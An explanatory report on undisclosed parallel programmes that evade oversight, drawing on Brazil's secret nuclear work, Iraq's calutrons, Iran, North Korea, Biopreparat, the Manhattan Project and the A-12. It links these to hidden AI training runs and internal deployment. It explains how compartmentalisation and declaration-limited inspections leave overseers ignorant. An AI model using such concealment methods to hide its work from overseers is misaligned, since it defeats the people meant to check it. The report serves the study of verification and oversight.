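# Undisclosed parallel programmes and the evasion of oversight in high-stakes technology projects

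## What is an undisclosed parallel programme?

An undisclosed parallel programme is technical work that an organisation runs beside a declared project and keeps from an overseer entitled to know about it. An overseer is a body outside the project with a right to check it, such as an inspectorate, regulator, legislature, auditor or board. The word "parallel" comes from Brazil, where the military government began a secret nuclear programme in 1979 alongside its public one. Renata Dalaqua notes in her study of Brazil's centrifuges that people who worked on the secret programme prefer to call it "autonomous", and that those who call it "parallel" are usually critics.

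### Brazil's two nuclear programmes

On 27 June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with at least eight power reactors and the full nuclear fuel cycle, the plants that turn mined uranium into reactor fuel and process the fuel after use. Patti's *Origins and Evolution of the Brazilian Nuclear Program (1947-2011)*, which is based on Brazilian archives, describes no larger transfer of technology from an industrialised country to an industrialising one. Everything West Germany supplied came under safeguards, the inspections and accounting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A new state company, Nuclebrás, ran the Brazilian side.

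The deal delivered much less than it promised. Enrichment, which raises the share of fissile uranium, was to use a German "jet nozzle" method that nobody had proven at industrial scale. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil's Nuclear History*, the pilot plant closed before it had enriched any uranium. Germany also declined to hand over the technology for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. Brazil's National Security Council identified this gap in 1978, and France and Britain would not fill it unless Brazil accepted safeguards on all its nuclear work. By late 1978 President Ernesto Geisel had authorised a covert programme, according to the Wilson Center's *Brazilian Nuclear Cooperation with the People's Republic of China*. Patti treats the government paper of June 1979 as the programme's starting point.

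The best single inventory of the secret work is a top-secret paper that the council's secretary general, Danilo Venturini, sent to the president in February 1985, weeks before military rule ended. In the National Security Council's *Memorandum, Information for the President of Brazil, No. 011/85* (1985), he set out who was doing what:

| Project | Run by | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Solimões | Air force | Enrichment by laser; nuclear explosives "for peaceful purposes" |
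| Ciclone | Navy | Enrichment by centrifuge, with a demonstration plant |
| Remo | Navy | Nuclear propulsion for submarines |
| Atlantic | Army | Pure graphite; a small reactor able to produce plutonium |
| Procon | Nuclear commission | Uranium compounds for the other projects |
| Celeste | Nuclear commission | Reprocessing of used fuel to obtain plutonium |

The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that none of the armed services' routes to fissile material was under IAEA safeguards. Only the navy made much progress. It had two centrifuges within a few years and nine by 1984, and it first enriched uranium in September 1982, according to Dunlap's 2017 University of Chicago dissertation.

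Whether this was a bomb programme is still disputed. A "peaceful" nuclear explosive is nearly the same device as a bomb, and former president José Sarney confirmed in 2005 that the military had sought nuclear weapons. José Goldemberg, who helped to close the programme as science secretary, was more cautious, writing in the Arms Control Association's *Lessons From the Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2006) that the covert work could have led to weapons. The dispute matters less here because the programme was hidden whatever its purpose.

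Many people knew about the programme, including the president, the council's secretariat, the three military ministries, the heads of the nuclear commission (CNEN) and some of the staff of IPEN, a research institute in São Paulo. A later president of CNEN wrote that the commission hired and trained more than 3,000 scientists and technicians for the programme from 1982 onwards. Other accounts give 60 engineers and 120 technicians, but Dunlap suspects that this count covers only the navy. US intelligence analysts also had detailed knowledge of the military's role by December 1985, when they wrote the estimate *Brazil's Changing Nuclear Goals*.

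Accounts of when the programme became public differ by most of a decade, largely because they date different events. Michael Barletta's 1997 Stanford study, *The Military Program in Brazil*, puts the first press reports in the early 1980s. Patti writes that the programme became public after military rule ended in March 1985, which many summaries shorten to "in 1985". That year seems too early for any official disclosure. Barletta found that the programme's nature and purpose remained unclear after civilian government returned, and the Wisconsin Project's *Keeping the Lid on Nuclear Arms* records that governments went on denying its existence after 1985. In August 1986 the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported on an air force base at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, where the military had dug a shaft for nuclear tests. Sarney acknowledged the enrichment work on 4 September 1987. The government did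 not acknowledge the explosives work until the presidency of his successor, Fernando Collor de Mello, who sealed the shaft at a public ceremony in September 1990.

The most defensible answer is that information about the programme began to leak in the early 1980s, and that the government admitted to part of the programme in 1987 and the rest in 1990.

Even the 1987 admission is disputed. One source cited by the Wilson Center called Sarney's announcement a bluff, saying that Brazil's only enriched uranium came from China, where the head of CNEN had led a mission to buy some in December 1982. Barletta, however, credits IPEN with several kilograms of its own by 1987, though enriched to only 1.2 per cent. The files that might settle such points are incomplete. When a new president took over CNEN in 1990, he found that its sensitive documents had disappeared the night before.

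### Four questions to ask of any case

The Brazilian story yields four questions that apply equally well to a weapons laboratory, a car maker or an AI company.

- Who was entitled to know? In Brazil the candidates are the IAEA and the national Congress, and their claims were very different.
- What did the organisation declare? Brazil declared the German reactors and fuel plants, and inspectors had access to them.
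- What ran beside the declared work? The military services and CNEN ran their own enrichment, reactor and explosives projects.
- What kept the two apart? The secret projects had their own chain of command and their own money, some of it in bank accounts that the head of CNEN opened in 1981 and that a congressional inquiry traced in 1990. They also did without German equipment, so safeguards did not follow.

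Brazil's secret nuclear programme was never completely separate from its declared one. The navy staffed its centrifuge work partly with experts who had trained in the official programme, and it worked inside a civilian institute. An information barrier is a rule or practice that stops information passing between parts of an organisation or from it to an overseer. Such a barrier can block information in only one direction. In Brazil, skills passed from the declared programme to the secret one, but very little knowledge of the secret programme reached the declared one.

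Entitlement is the hardest of the four questions, and Brazil is a less clear case than its reputation suggests. Brazil had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA therefore had a right to inspect what Germany supplied, but no general right to inspect what Brazil built itself. Venturini could tell the president, with some plausibility, that the secret projects respected Brazil's external commitments.

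Congress has the better claim. It had already held an inquiry into the declared programme under the German agreement, at which physicists criticised the deal's cost and its untested enrichment method. Its right to know about the undeclared work became explicit only with the 1988 constitution, which restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes and made it subject to congressional approval. By then Sarney had admitted to the enrichment, but the government had still not admitted to the explosives work, although the press had reported on the test shaft in 1986. The case comes closest to the strict definition between 1988 and 1990, when Congress had a right to an official account of the explosives work but had only newspaper reports.

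Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN) was coordinating the secret programme, so it does not count as an overseer, even though it seemed the natural domestic check because it licensed radioactive sources across the country.

### Secrecy, silence and concealment

People often use "secret programme" for three situations that call for different judgements.

An organisation may hide work from rivals while its overseer knows about it. US special access programmes, for example, are classified programmes that limit access more strictly than their classification level alone requires. They are hidden from foreign governments and nearly all Americans, but the Pentagon must report on them to the defence committees of Congress. Oversight still works if those reports are honest and someone reads them.

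An organisation may also stay silent where it has no duty to disclose. Brazil, for example, had no duty to tell the IAEA about its centrifuges. Other governments had good reason to be alarmed by them, but the remedy was to create a duty. Brazil and Argentina did so in 1991, when they agreed to open all their nuclear facilities to a joint agency and to the IAEA. Until then, access depended on goodwill. In 1988 Sarney arranged for Argentina's president to tour the Brazilian navy's enrichment site, which IAEA inspectors still had no right to enter.

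This report's title refers only to programmes concealed in breach of a duty to disclose them. In the 1980s, for example, Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA, but it enriched uranium at sites it left out of its declarations.

The same work can fall into different categories for different overseers, as Brazil's did for the IAEA and for Congress. Its category can also change when the law changes, even if the work stays the same. An accusation of concealment is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the overseer, the duty and the date.

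### How an overseer can be left ignorant without a plot

Compartmentalisation means dividing work so that each person learns only what their own task requires. Brazil's programme was compartmentalised at several levels. Each service pursued its own route to fissile material, and the army and air force teams worked in relative isolation from civilian specialists. Only four-star admirals knew all the elements of the navy's share, according to the Brazilian defence analyst João Roberto Martins Filho. A chemist on Procon could make uranium compounds to specification for years without learning which project would use them.

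A programme can therefore have thousands of staff, very few of whom could describe it. An overseer can also ask honest people sensible questions and still learn nothing. Suppose an inspector at one of the German-supplied plants had interviewed every engineer on the site. Most could truthfully have said that they knew of no undeclared enrichment. Only the handful of people who had divided up the work would have had to lie, and the inspector had no reason to meet them.

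In Brazil that result was intentional. Venturini wrote that the work required "a high degree of secrecy", and the council supervised it accordingly. But much the same ignorance can arise when nobody intends it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite evidence that its booster seals could fail in the cold. She used the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation loses information through its own division of labour. Engineers held the detailed evidence about the seals. Managers at each level of review condensed what they had received from the level below, and their reports conveyed less of the doubt. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying. The NASA managers who heard them did not pass the argument on to the officials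 who made the final decision, and on Vaughan's reading the agency's rules did not require them to. NASA's safety staff were poorly placed to notice because they relied for their information on the people whose work they were checking.

Vaughan's account is an interpretation, and readers who put more weight on schedule pressure or individual misjudgement have disputed it. Whichever explanation is right, the mechanism she describes can affect any overseer who relies on summaries from inside a large organisation.

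An overseer's not knowing about something is weak evidence that anyone hid it. Investigators need other proof of concealment, such as a false declaration, an instruction to keep quiet, or files that disappear overnight. They can just as easily make the opposite error of assuming that nothing was hidden because the compartmentalisation began as ordinary security or management. Ordinary compartmentalisation can still hide a deliberate omission, because so few people know enough to contradict it.

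### The terms needed for AI

In AI, the work that an overseer might fail to see is usually a training run, the computation that produces or further improves a model. Compute is processing capacity or its use. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and measure hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI data centres use. At its peak, an H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in training. Assuming a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 30,000 chips a little over three months. A run of that size needs a large building and a great deal of electricity, but the resulting model is a set of files. Its developer can use it inside the company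 to write code or run experiments, whether or not it ever goes on sale. This is called internal deployment, and it can go on for months before anyone outside hears of the model.

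## How did states hide weapons programmes from inspectors?

In the 1980s Iraq and the Soviet Union each ran a weapons programme that broke a treaty it had joined. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre twice a year but did not find the country's enrichment work. The Soviet Union did not have to host such visits, because the treaty it was breaking, the Biological Weapons Convention, did not provide for inspections.

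### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's duty to disclose was much clearer than Brazil's. It had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* by Leslie Thorne (1992), who led an inspection team there after the Gulf War. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* by Robert Kelley (2023), another former inspector, describes two main kinds of safeguards agreement. Under the older kind, a state places only some of its nuclear materials and plants under safeguards. Iraq had the kind introduced in 1972 for members of the treaty, which requires a far more comprehensive declaration.

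The IAEA's right to inspect was much narrower than Iraq's duty to declare. On routine visits, inspectors went to agreed points in the facilities Iraq had declared and checked the material Iraq had listed there. These visits covered four areas of the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad: two research reactors, a small laboratory that made fuel, and a store. Together, Thorne writes, they took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The visits were meant to confirm that none of the reactors' highly enriched uranium, which a state could divert to a bomb, had gone missing.

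Alongside this declared work, Iraq was pursuing three ways of enriching uranium: electromagnetic separation, which was its main effort, centrifuges and chemical enrichment. In electromagnetic separation, machines called calutrons send a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms, which a bomb needs, follow a tighter curve than the heavier ones and land in a different place. The United States had used the method in the Manhattan Project, its wartime atomic bomb programme, and then abandoned it. Iraq had calutron equipment at Tuwaitha, outside the areas that inspectors visited, and at a plant called Tarmiya, and it planned a duplicate of Tarmiya further north. It also secretly produced six grams of plutonium. It had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some a by-product of making fertiliser.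 A weapons design group worked from buildings in central Baghdad under the name Petrochemical 3.

Journalists had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but Thorne writes that nobody had hard information. National governments held what little more was known. This changed only after Iraq lost the war over Kuwait. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare everything it had that could contribute to a nuclear weapon, and authorised the IAEA to inspect both known and suspected sites. On 18 April Iraq denied having any weapons-usable material. Nine days later it admitted to some material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about.

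The first team, of 35 people, arrived in mid-May and soon located most of the declared fuel. Iraqi staff had moved the used fuel out of Tuwaitha at the height of the bombing and buried it in farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where. At Tuwaitha itself, someone had stripped the wrecked buildings of equipment, and in one area had apparently wrecked some of them further after the bombing and scattered debris to cover traces of earlier activity. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and many rows of identical distribution cabinets, neither of which made sense for that kind of factory.

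The IAEA team in Iraq had come looking for centrifuges because governments had told the agency to expect them. Reconnaissance photographs showed that, just after the team left, Iraqis had dug up large discs near Tuwaitha, which turned out to be calutron magnets. At about the same time, information surfaced about a calutron programme, and veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutron work studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya.

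A second team of inspectors set out to find the equipment. Guards at a military camp turned the team away, and when it got in three days later the equipment had gone. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. On 7 July, facing a Security Council deadline, Iraq handed over a list of its enrichment equipment. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Iraq's foreign minister still described a "peaceful nuclear programme" in a letter that day.

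Iraq admitted to weapons research only in October 1991, after inspectors had seized documents from buildings in Baghdad and Iraqi officials had held the inspectors in a car park for several days to get the papers back. Iraq continued to deny narrower points and, according to an IAEA account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, to conceal parts of its centrifuge and weapons work, although it released more information after high-level talks in 1993. In 1995 the IAEA confirmed its long-held belief that Iraq had run the centrifuge work at Rashdiya. Iraqi officials also admitted that year that, after invading Kuwait, they had begun a rushed plan to extract bomb material from the declared reactor fuel. By December 1998, when its inspectors left the country, the IAEA had assembled what it called a comprehensive and coherent picture of the past programme, after more than seven years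 of work with powers that inspectors do not ordinarily have.

Iraq kept its undeclared work separate from its declared work partly through secrecy, including a large purchasing network that inspectors traced in late 1991. The inspection rules also contributed greatly to this separation. Inspectors went to the sites Iraq had listed, but the secret work was elsewhere, and the secret uranium was not in any of the accounts they checked.

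Most of the blame for this seems to lie with the rules and the lack of information rather than with the inspectors, who did their narrow job accurately, as far as anyone has shown. The IAEA could go beyond the list by demanding a "special inspection", but Kelley argues that it has in effect forfeited this right by hardly ever using it. He counts two minor exceptions in about 50 years, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, both after the Iraqi discoveries. A bolder agency might at least have asked about the other three quarters of Tuwaitha. But it would have needed a reason to pick Tarmiya out of all the factories in Iraq, and nobody had yet given it one.

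### Why checking the list could not find the secret work

Safeguards inspectors rarely measure every item a state has declared. They choose some at random and infer the condition of the rest. The chance of catching a falsified item is:

P = 1 − C(N−D, n) / C(N, n)

- N is the number of items the state has declared.
- D is the number of those items that the state has falsified, for example by replacing the uranium in a container with something else.
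- n is the number of items the inspector chooses.
- C(a, b) is the number of different ways to choose b items from a.
- P is the probability that the sample contains at least one falsified item.

The inspector could draw C(N, n) different samples, all equally likely. Of these, C(N−D, n) contain only genuine items. The chance that the inspector sees nothing wrong is the second number divided by the first, and the chance of detection is 1 minus that result.

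Suppose a state has declared 1,000 items and falsified 50 of them. The first item an inspector draws is genuine with probability 950/1,000, the second, if the first was genuine, with probability 949/999, and so on. After 59 draws, the chance that all were genuine is about 4.4 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95.6 per cent chance of finding at least one false item. Only 57 draws are needed to pass 95 per cent. The figure of 59 comes from a simpler calculation that gives every draw the same 5 per cent chance of finding a false item.

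The result depends heavily on how many items the state has falsified:

| Falsified items among 1,000 declared | Chance that a random sample of 59 includes one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 95.6% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 1 | 5.9% |

Inspectors calculate how many items a state would have to falsify to collect enough material for one bomb, then choose a sample large enough to detect tampering on that scale. If each item holds very little material, the state must tamper with a great many, so a modest sample is enough. But if a single container holds enough for a bomb, inspectors may have to check nearly all of them. This method assumes that inspectors can recognise a false item when they measure it, and that the state cannot learn in advance which items they will check and restore those items in time.

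Sampling cannot find an item the state never declared, because inspectors draw the sample only from the N declared items. Even measuring all 1,000 declared items, which would be certain to expose any false one, would not reveal an undeclared item. For the same reason, more frequent checks of the fuel at Tuwaitha would not have revealed the nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that Iraq had not reported.

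The zero applies only to the draw. An inspector on site may still notice something odd, as the first team did with the electricity supply at Tarmiya. But that team was there only because the Security Council had given it the right to visit.

### From correctness to completeness

Inspectors now assess separately whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it says is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it omits nothing it should include. Iraq's account of its reactor fuel seems to have been correct, but its declaration as a whole was far from complete. Agreements of the 1972 type required declarations to be both correct and complete, but the routine inspections under them mainly tested correctness.

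The IAEA's first two serious attempts to check whether a state had declared everything took place under unusual conditions, with the Security Council's backing in Iraq and the government's help in South Africa. Kelley records that South Africa built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991, disclosed them in 1993 and invited the IAEA to visit every site involved. The agency's accountants could work out, with some difficulty, how much weapons material the country had made and what had become of it. Accounting for the weapons themselves was harder because South Africa had destroyed most of the records along with the devices. The IAEA still needed a method that would work with most states, which had neither been defeated nor volunteered to disclose a weapons programme.

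The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a standard text that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must also declare uranium mines, fuel-cycle research even where it uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can enter any building on such a site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to visit other places in the country to resolve doubts about whether the declaration is correct and complete. On these visits they may swab surfaces for laboratory analysis. Enrichment tends to leave microscopic particles, which can reveal work that has stopped or moved.

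Under these rules Iraq would have had to describe the rest of Tuwaitha and admit inspectors to it at short notice, which would probably have made calutron work there very hard to conceal. Work at Tarmiya would have been easier to hide because it was not a declared nuclear site. The protocol gives inspectors much more freedom to follow leads, but to visit Tarmiya the IAEA would still have needed some reason to suspect it, such as a satellite image, a trade record or a tip from a government.

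The protocol is also voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline to sign it. It mainly covers nuclear material and the industry that handles it. A team designing a weapon with computers and ordinary explosives may have no uranium for a swab to pick up, and Kelley notes that the IAEA has largely lacked expertise in weapons. Inspections also cannot prove that nothing is hidden. After years of checks, the strongest conclusion the agency reaches about a state is that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use, based on finding no sign of undeclared material or activities. That judgement can be wrong, and it depends on how widely the inspectors have looked.

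Inspectors can also reach the right conclusion without changing what governments do. By 2003 the IAEA had a large, experienced team for Iraq, and Iraq was cooperating extensively. Kelley writes that the inspectors thoroughly documented the absence of any nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, partly on the ground that Iraq had forbidden weapons.

### Iran and North Korea

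Iran's two best-known enrichment plants became public before Iran had explained them. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a plant at Natanz. Under the rules then in force, Iran did not yet have to declare an unfinished plant with no uranium in it. The clearer breach was that Iran had imported uranium and tested centrifuges with it without telling the IAEA. MEED's *Tehran gets mixed report* summarised the agency's finding as a consistent effort to mislead over the programme's scope. Iran signed the Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003, but 22 years later the IAEA's board was still calling on Iran to implement it (IAEA, 2025). The second plant, Fordow, lies inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, four days before the United States, Britain and France announced that they knew. Iran said this was early enough, because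 it had to declare a plant only 180 days before bringing in uranium. The IAEA replied that Iran had agreed in 2003 to declare new plants as soon as it decided to build them, and could not withdraw from that agreement on its own. In The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, attributes the underground sites to the threat of American and Israeli attack. That threat may well explain why Iran built inside a mountain, but it does not explain the timing of the declaration.

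The IAEA's inspections in Iran now cover a single site, as its inspections in Iraq did in the 1980s. Inspectors worked in Iran almost daily before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). That autumn, the head of the IAEA (2025), Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had been back to many of the undamaged sites. Press accounts such as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) omit those visits and describe the Bushehr power station as the only facility inspected since the bombing. But Bushehr was the only place they inspected in the last quarter, as Grossi said in The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026).

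In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The IAEA cannot verify the location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or of a further 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. The main question about Iran was once whether its declarations were complete, but inspectors can no longer confirm that its declared stock is correct either. They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began, and CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it does not know the plant's exact location. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, according to the Persian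 text of the report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The images cannot show what the vehicles were carrying. As Tabnak points out, the agency's inability to verify the stock does not prove that Iran has diverted it.

North Korea kept its enrichment work out of inspectors' sight, although they did find a problem with its plutonium declaration. It declared its plutonium work in 1992, but the IAEA's laboratory results did not match the declaration. When the agency demanded a special inspection the following year, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which helps explain why the agency has been so reluctant to try again. American officials accused North Korea of a separate enrichment programme in 2002. North Korea denied this for years, and in April 2009 it expelled the inspectors monitoring its reactor complex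 at Yongbyon. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a completed centrifuge hall at the same complex and told them it held 2,000 machines. Because the hall had appeared within about 18 months, the visitors suspected that North Korea had developed the technology earlier at a site it had not shown them. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies largely on satellite images, so it cannot properly check whether any North Korean figure is correct or complete.

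### Biopreparat and a ban without inspectors

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and the treaty came into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapon (CISSM, 2019). It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but allows them to work with dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, such as making vaccines.

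It is hard to say who was entitled to know about a breach. The convention set up no inspectorate and did not require states to list their laboratories. A government that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. From 1987 the parties exchanged yearly reports on some of their research centres, but these were not legally binding and nobody checked them. The other parties had a right to Soviet compliance but almost no way to check it, so on a strict reading no overseer existed. The Soviet programme was still a deception, and a much clearer breach of international law than Brazil's centrifuges.

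In the mid-1970s, just as the international ban on biological weapons took effect, the Soviet government began building a large research organisation called Biopreparat. Its declared purpose was civilian, which the National Security Archive, a documentation centre in Washington, calls a cover story. Some Biopreparat institutes were developing microbes as weapons, while the armed forces ran their own laboratories. Estimates of the whole programme's staff go as high as 65,000.

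Some of those people may not have known what their own work was for. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, said that for a long time he did not realise he was breaking the treaty. His team had made a form of plague that could survive in the air outside a laboratory. As a defector, he had obvious reasons to play down what he knew, and a director was better placed than most to guess the purpose of the work. But his claim could still be true. To protect its soldiers, a country would also study how an infection spreads through the air, so the same experiment could look defensive to the person running it.

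The clearest warning to outsiders came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 64 people. A military biological laboratory stood just upwind of the neighbourhood where people fell ill, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Spores in food usually attack the gut and spores in the air attack the lungs, so the patients' symptoms could have helped show which explanation was right, but foreign doctors could not examine the patients or see their records. In 1980 American intelligence analysts concluded that the laboratory was to blame. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), some allied governments and independent American experts thought the evidence was thin.

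The sceptics had reason for doubt at the time, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and a satellite image of a laboratory cannot show what is in its air filters. A team with a right to visit could probably have settled the matter in weeks by interviewing families and mapping the cases. When American and Russian researchers did this in the early 1990s, they found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

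In late October 1989 Pasechnik, in France for work, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. He was the first senior member of the programme to defect. Britain and the United States protested privately to Moscow. Internal papers described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders debated the cover-up while continuing to rebuff the complaints.

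The first foreign visits to Biopreparat took place in January 1991, by agreement, because nobody had a right to inspect it. British and American experts toured four institutes and saw equipment, including chambers for testing airborne germs, that seemed to be part of a weapons programme, but their hosts said it was for defence. The visitors could see a fermenter and still have to argue about its purpose, whereas an undeclared calutron in Iraq was proof of a breach by itself, because Iraq had to declare its enrichment work.

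That argument became much easier to settle after the second major defection. Kanatjan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, had run one of the largest Soviet production plants and risen to deputy director of Biopreparat. He left for the United States in 1992, after 17 years in the organisation. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek claims to have given American officials their first comprehensive picture of its activities. This somewhat understates the contribution of Pasechnik, whose evidence had led to the visits, but Pasechnik had headed only one institute, while Alibek had helped to run the whole system and knew how its parts fitted together.

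By then Russia had begun to admit to the programme. In the spring of 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work, and by June he had acknowledged that military researchers trying to make a germ weapon had caused the deadly Sverdlovsk outbreak thirteen years earlier. Most people outside government still knew little about how the West had learned of the programme. In January 1993 The Spectator (1993) named Pasechnik, which it said no British publication had done before, and reported signs that Yeltsin's order was being disobeyed.

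In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to mutual visits to check that biological weapons work had stopped. Over the next two years British and American experts visited several former Biopreparat sites. The visits lapsed in the mid-1990s because the governments could not agree on terms for the military laboratories. Russia has never opened them, including the one in Sverdlovsk, to foreign inspectors.

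## What happened when secret government projects were closed to their own overseers?

Iraq and the Soviet Union hid weapons work from foreign governments. In three American projects, secrecy also shut out people inside the government whose job was to check the work: a Senate committee, the Pentagon's cost analysts and most of the Justice Department's lawyers.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of the Second World War, and Congress approved nearly all of the money without knowing what it was for. President Franklin Roosevelt paid for early research from emergency funds he controlled. The Army then drew the construction money from broad budget headings, such as "Expediting Production", which Congress had approved for general war work.

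In 1943 Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that looked for waste and profiteering in war contracts. The Senate had given it subpoena power in 1941, according to the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview*. The committee came across a suspicious plant near Pasco, Washington, and asked its managers to testify. The plant was Hanford, which would make plutonium for the atomic bomb. On 17 June the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, telephoned Truman and asked him to leave the plant alone (History.com, *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant*, 2009), and Truman agreed at once.

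A month after the call, Truman knew enough to tell a former Senate colleague in a letter that the plant was for a secret weapon that would cause a terrific explosion. But he had given up the chance to check how the Army was spending the money. Complaints about Hanford kept reaching his committee, and when he asked again in March 1944, Stimson again refused.

By then Stimson had begun telling a few members of Congress, because the sums had become too large to hide in the Army's budget without help. In February 1944 he and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House, and in June they briefed four senators. The leaders agreed to get the money through without debate, but other members were still asking questions. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, the project's commander recalled advising Stimson on how to stop a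 congressman from visiting the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In the spring of 1945 the War Department relented and showed five members of the House Appropriations Committee around Oak Ridge. Before that visit, the department seems to have formally briefed only seven of the 531 members of Congress.

Truman became vice president in January 1945 and still received no briefing. After Roosevelt died on 12 April, Stimson wrote to the new president to ask for a meeting, describing the subject only as a highly secret matter (the teaching site DocsTeach reproduces the letter). Truman had his first full briefing on 25 April, less than four months before the bombs fell on Japan.

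The Soviet government had known far more, and for longer. Its intelligence services had received reports on British and American bomb research since 1941. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, described the plutonium bomb to them in detail. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information from the laboratory. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American design. All three spies had jobs inside the project, so turning away senators did nothing to stop them. Compartmentalisation may have limited what each could steal.

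Secrecy also put the project's own workers at risk. Staff at Oak Ridge were storing growing amounts of enriched uranium without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the danger when he visited from Los Alamos. His colleague Richard Feynman later recalled that the Army let him explain the danger to the plant's engineers only after he said that Los Alamos could not otherwise take responsibility for their safety.

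### The A-12

The A-12 was a stealth bomber designed to fly from aircraft carriers. In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop it at a target price of $4.379 billion. The companies would have to pay all costs above the contract's ceiling of $4.777 billion. The A-12 was a special access programme from the beginning, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

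Congress knew about the aircraft programme, so it was not an undisclosed parallel programme. A law described by the Congressional Research Service (1989) even required the Pentagon to send Congress regular cost reports on the aircraft, but secrecy hid the programme's condition.

A small Pentagon office under Gary Christle normally checked the cost of large contracts. Its analysts used earned value, a method that compares the budget for the work a contractor has finished with what that work actually cost. If work budgeted at $1 billion has cost $1.2 billion, and the rest of a $4 billion contract goes the same way, the final bill will be $4.8 billion. Wayne Abba, who worked for Christle, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that classification prevented the office from carrying out its routine oversight of the A-12. The Navy sent the figures to the Defense Secretary's office every quarter,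 but that office kept them under special access rules.

Christle's office got access on 26 March 1990, because Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was reviewing four major aircraft programmes. Christle needed only a day or two to conclude that the contract would finish at least $1 billion over its ceiling, and he told the inspector general that the signs were easy to see. His estimate was one of several warnings to reach senior officials, including John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition:

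| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff projected a cost $500 million over the ceiling and a year's delay | The comptroller's office withdrew the draft after the Navy Secretary and Betti disagreed with it |
| 4 April 1990 | Christle briefed Betti on the $1 billion estimate | Betti backed plans to brief the Navy but did not check that it had answered |
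| 5 April | One of Betti's staff mentioned the estimate to Cheney | Nobody presented it as a serious obstacle |
| 13 April | General Dynamics told Betti that costs could pass the ceiling by $100–300 million, which it could absorb | Betti passed on the contractors' views to Cheney, but not his own staff's estimate |

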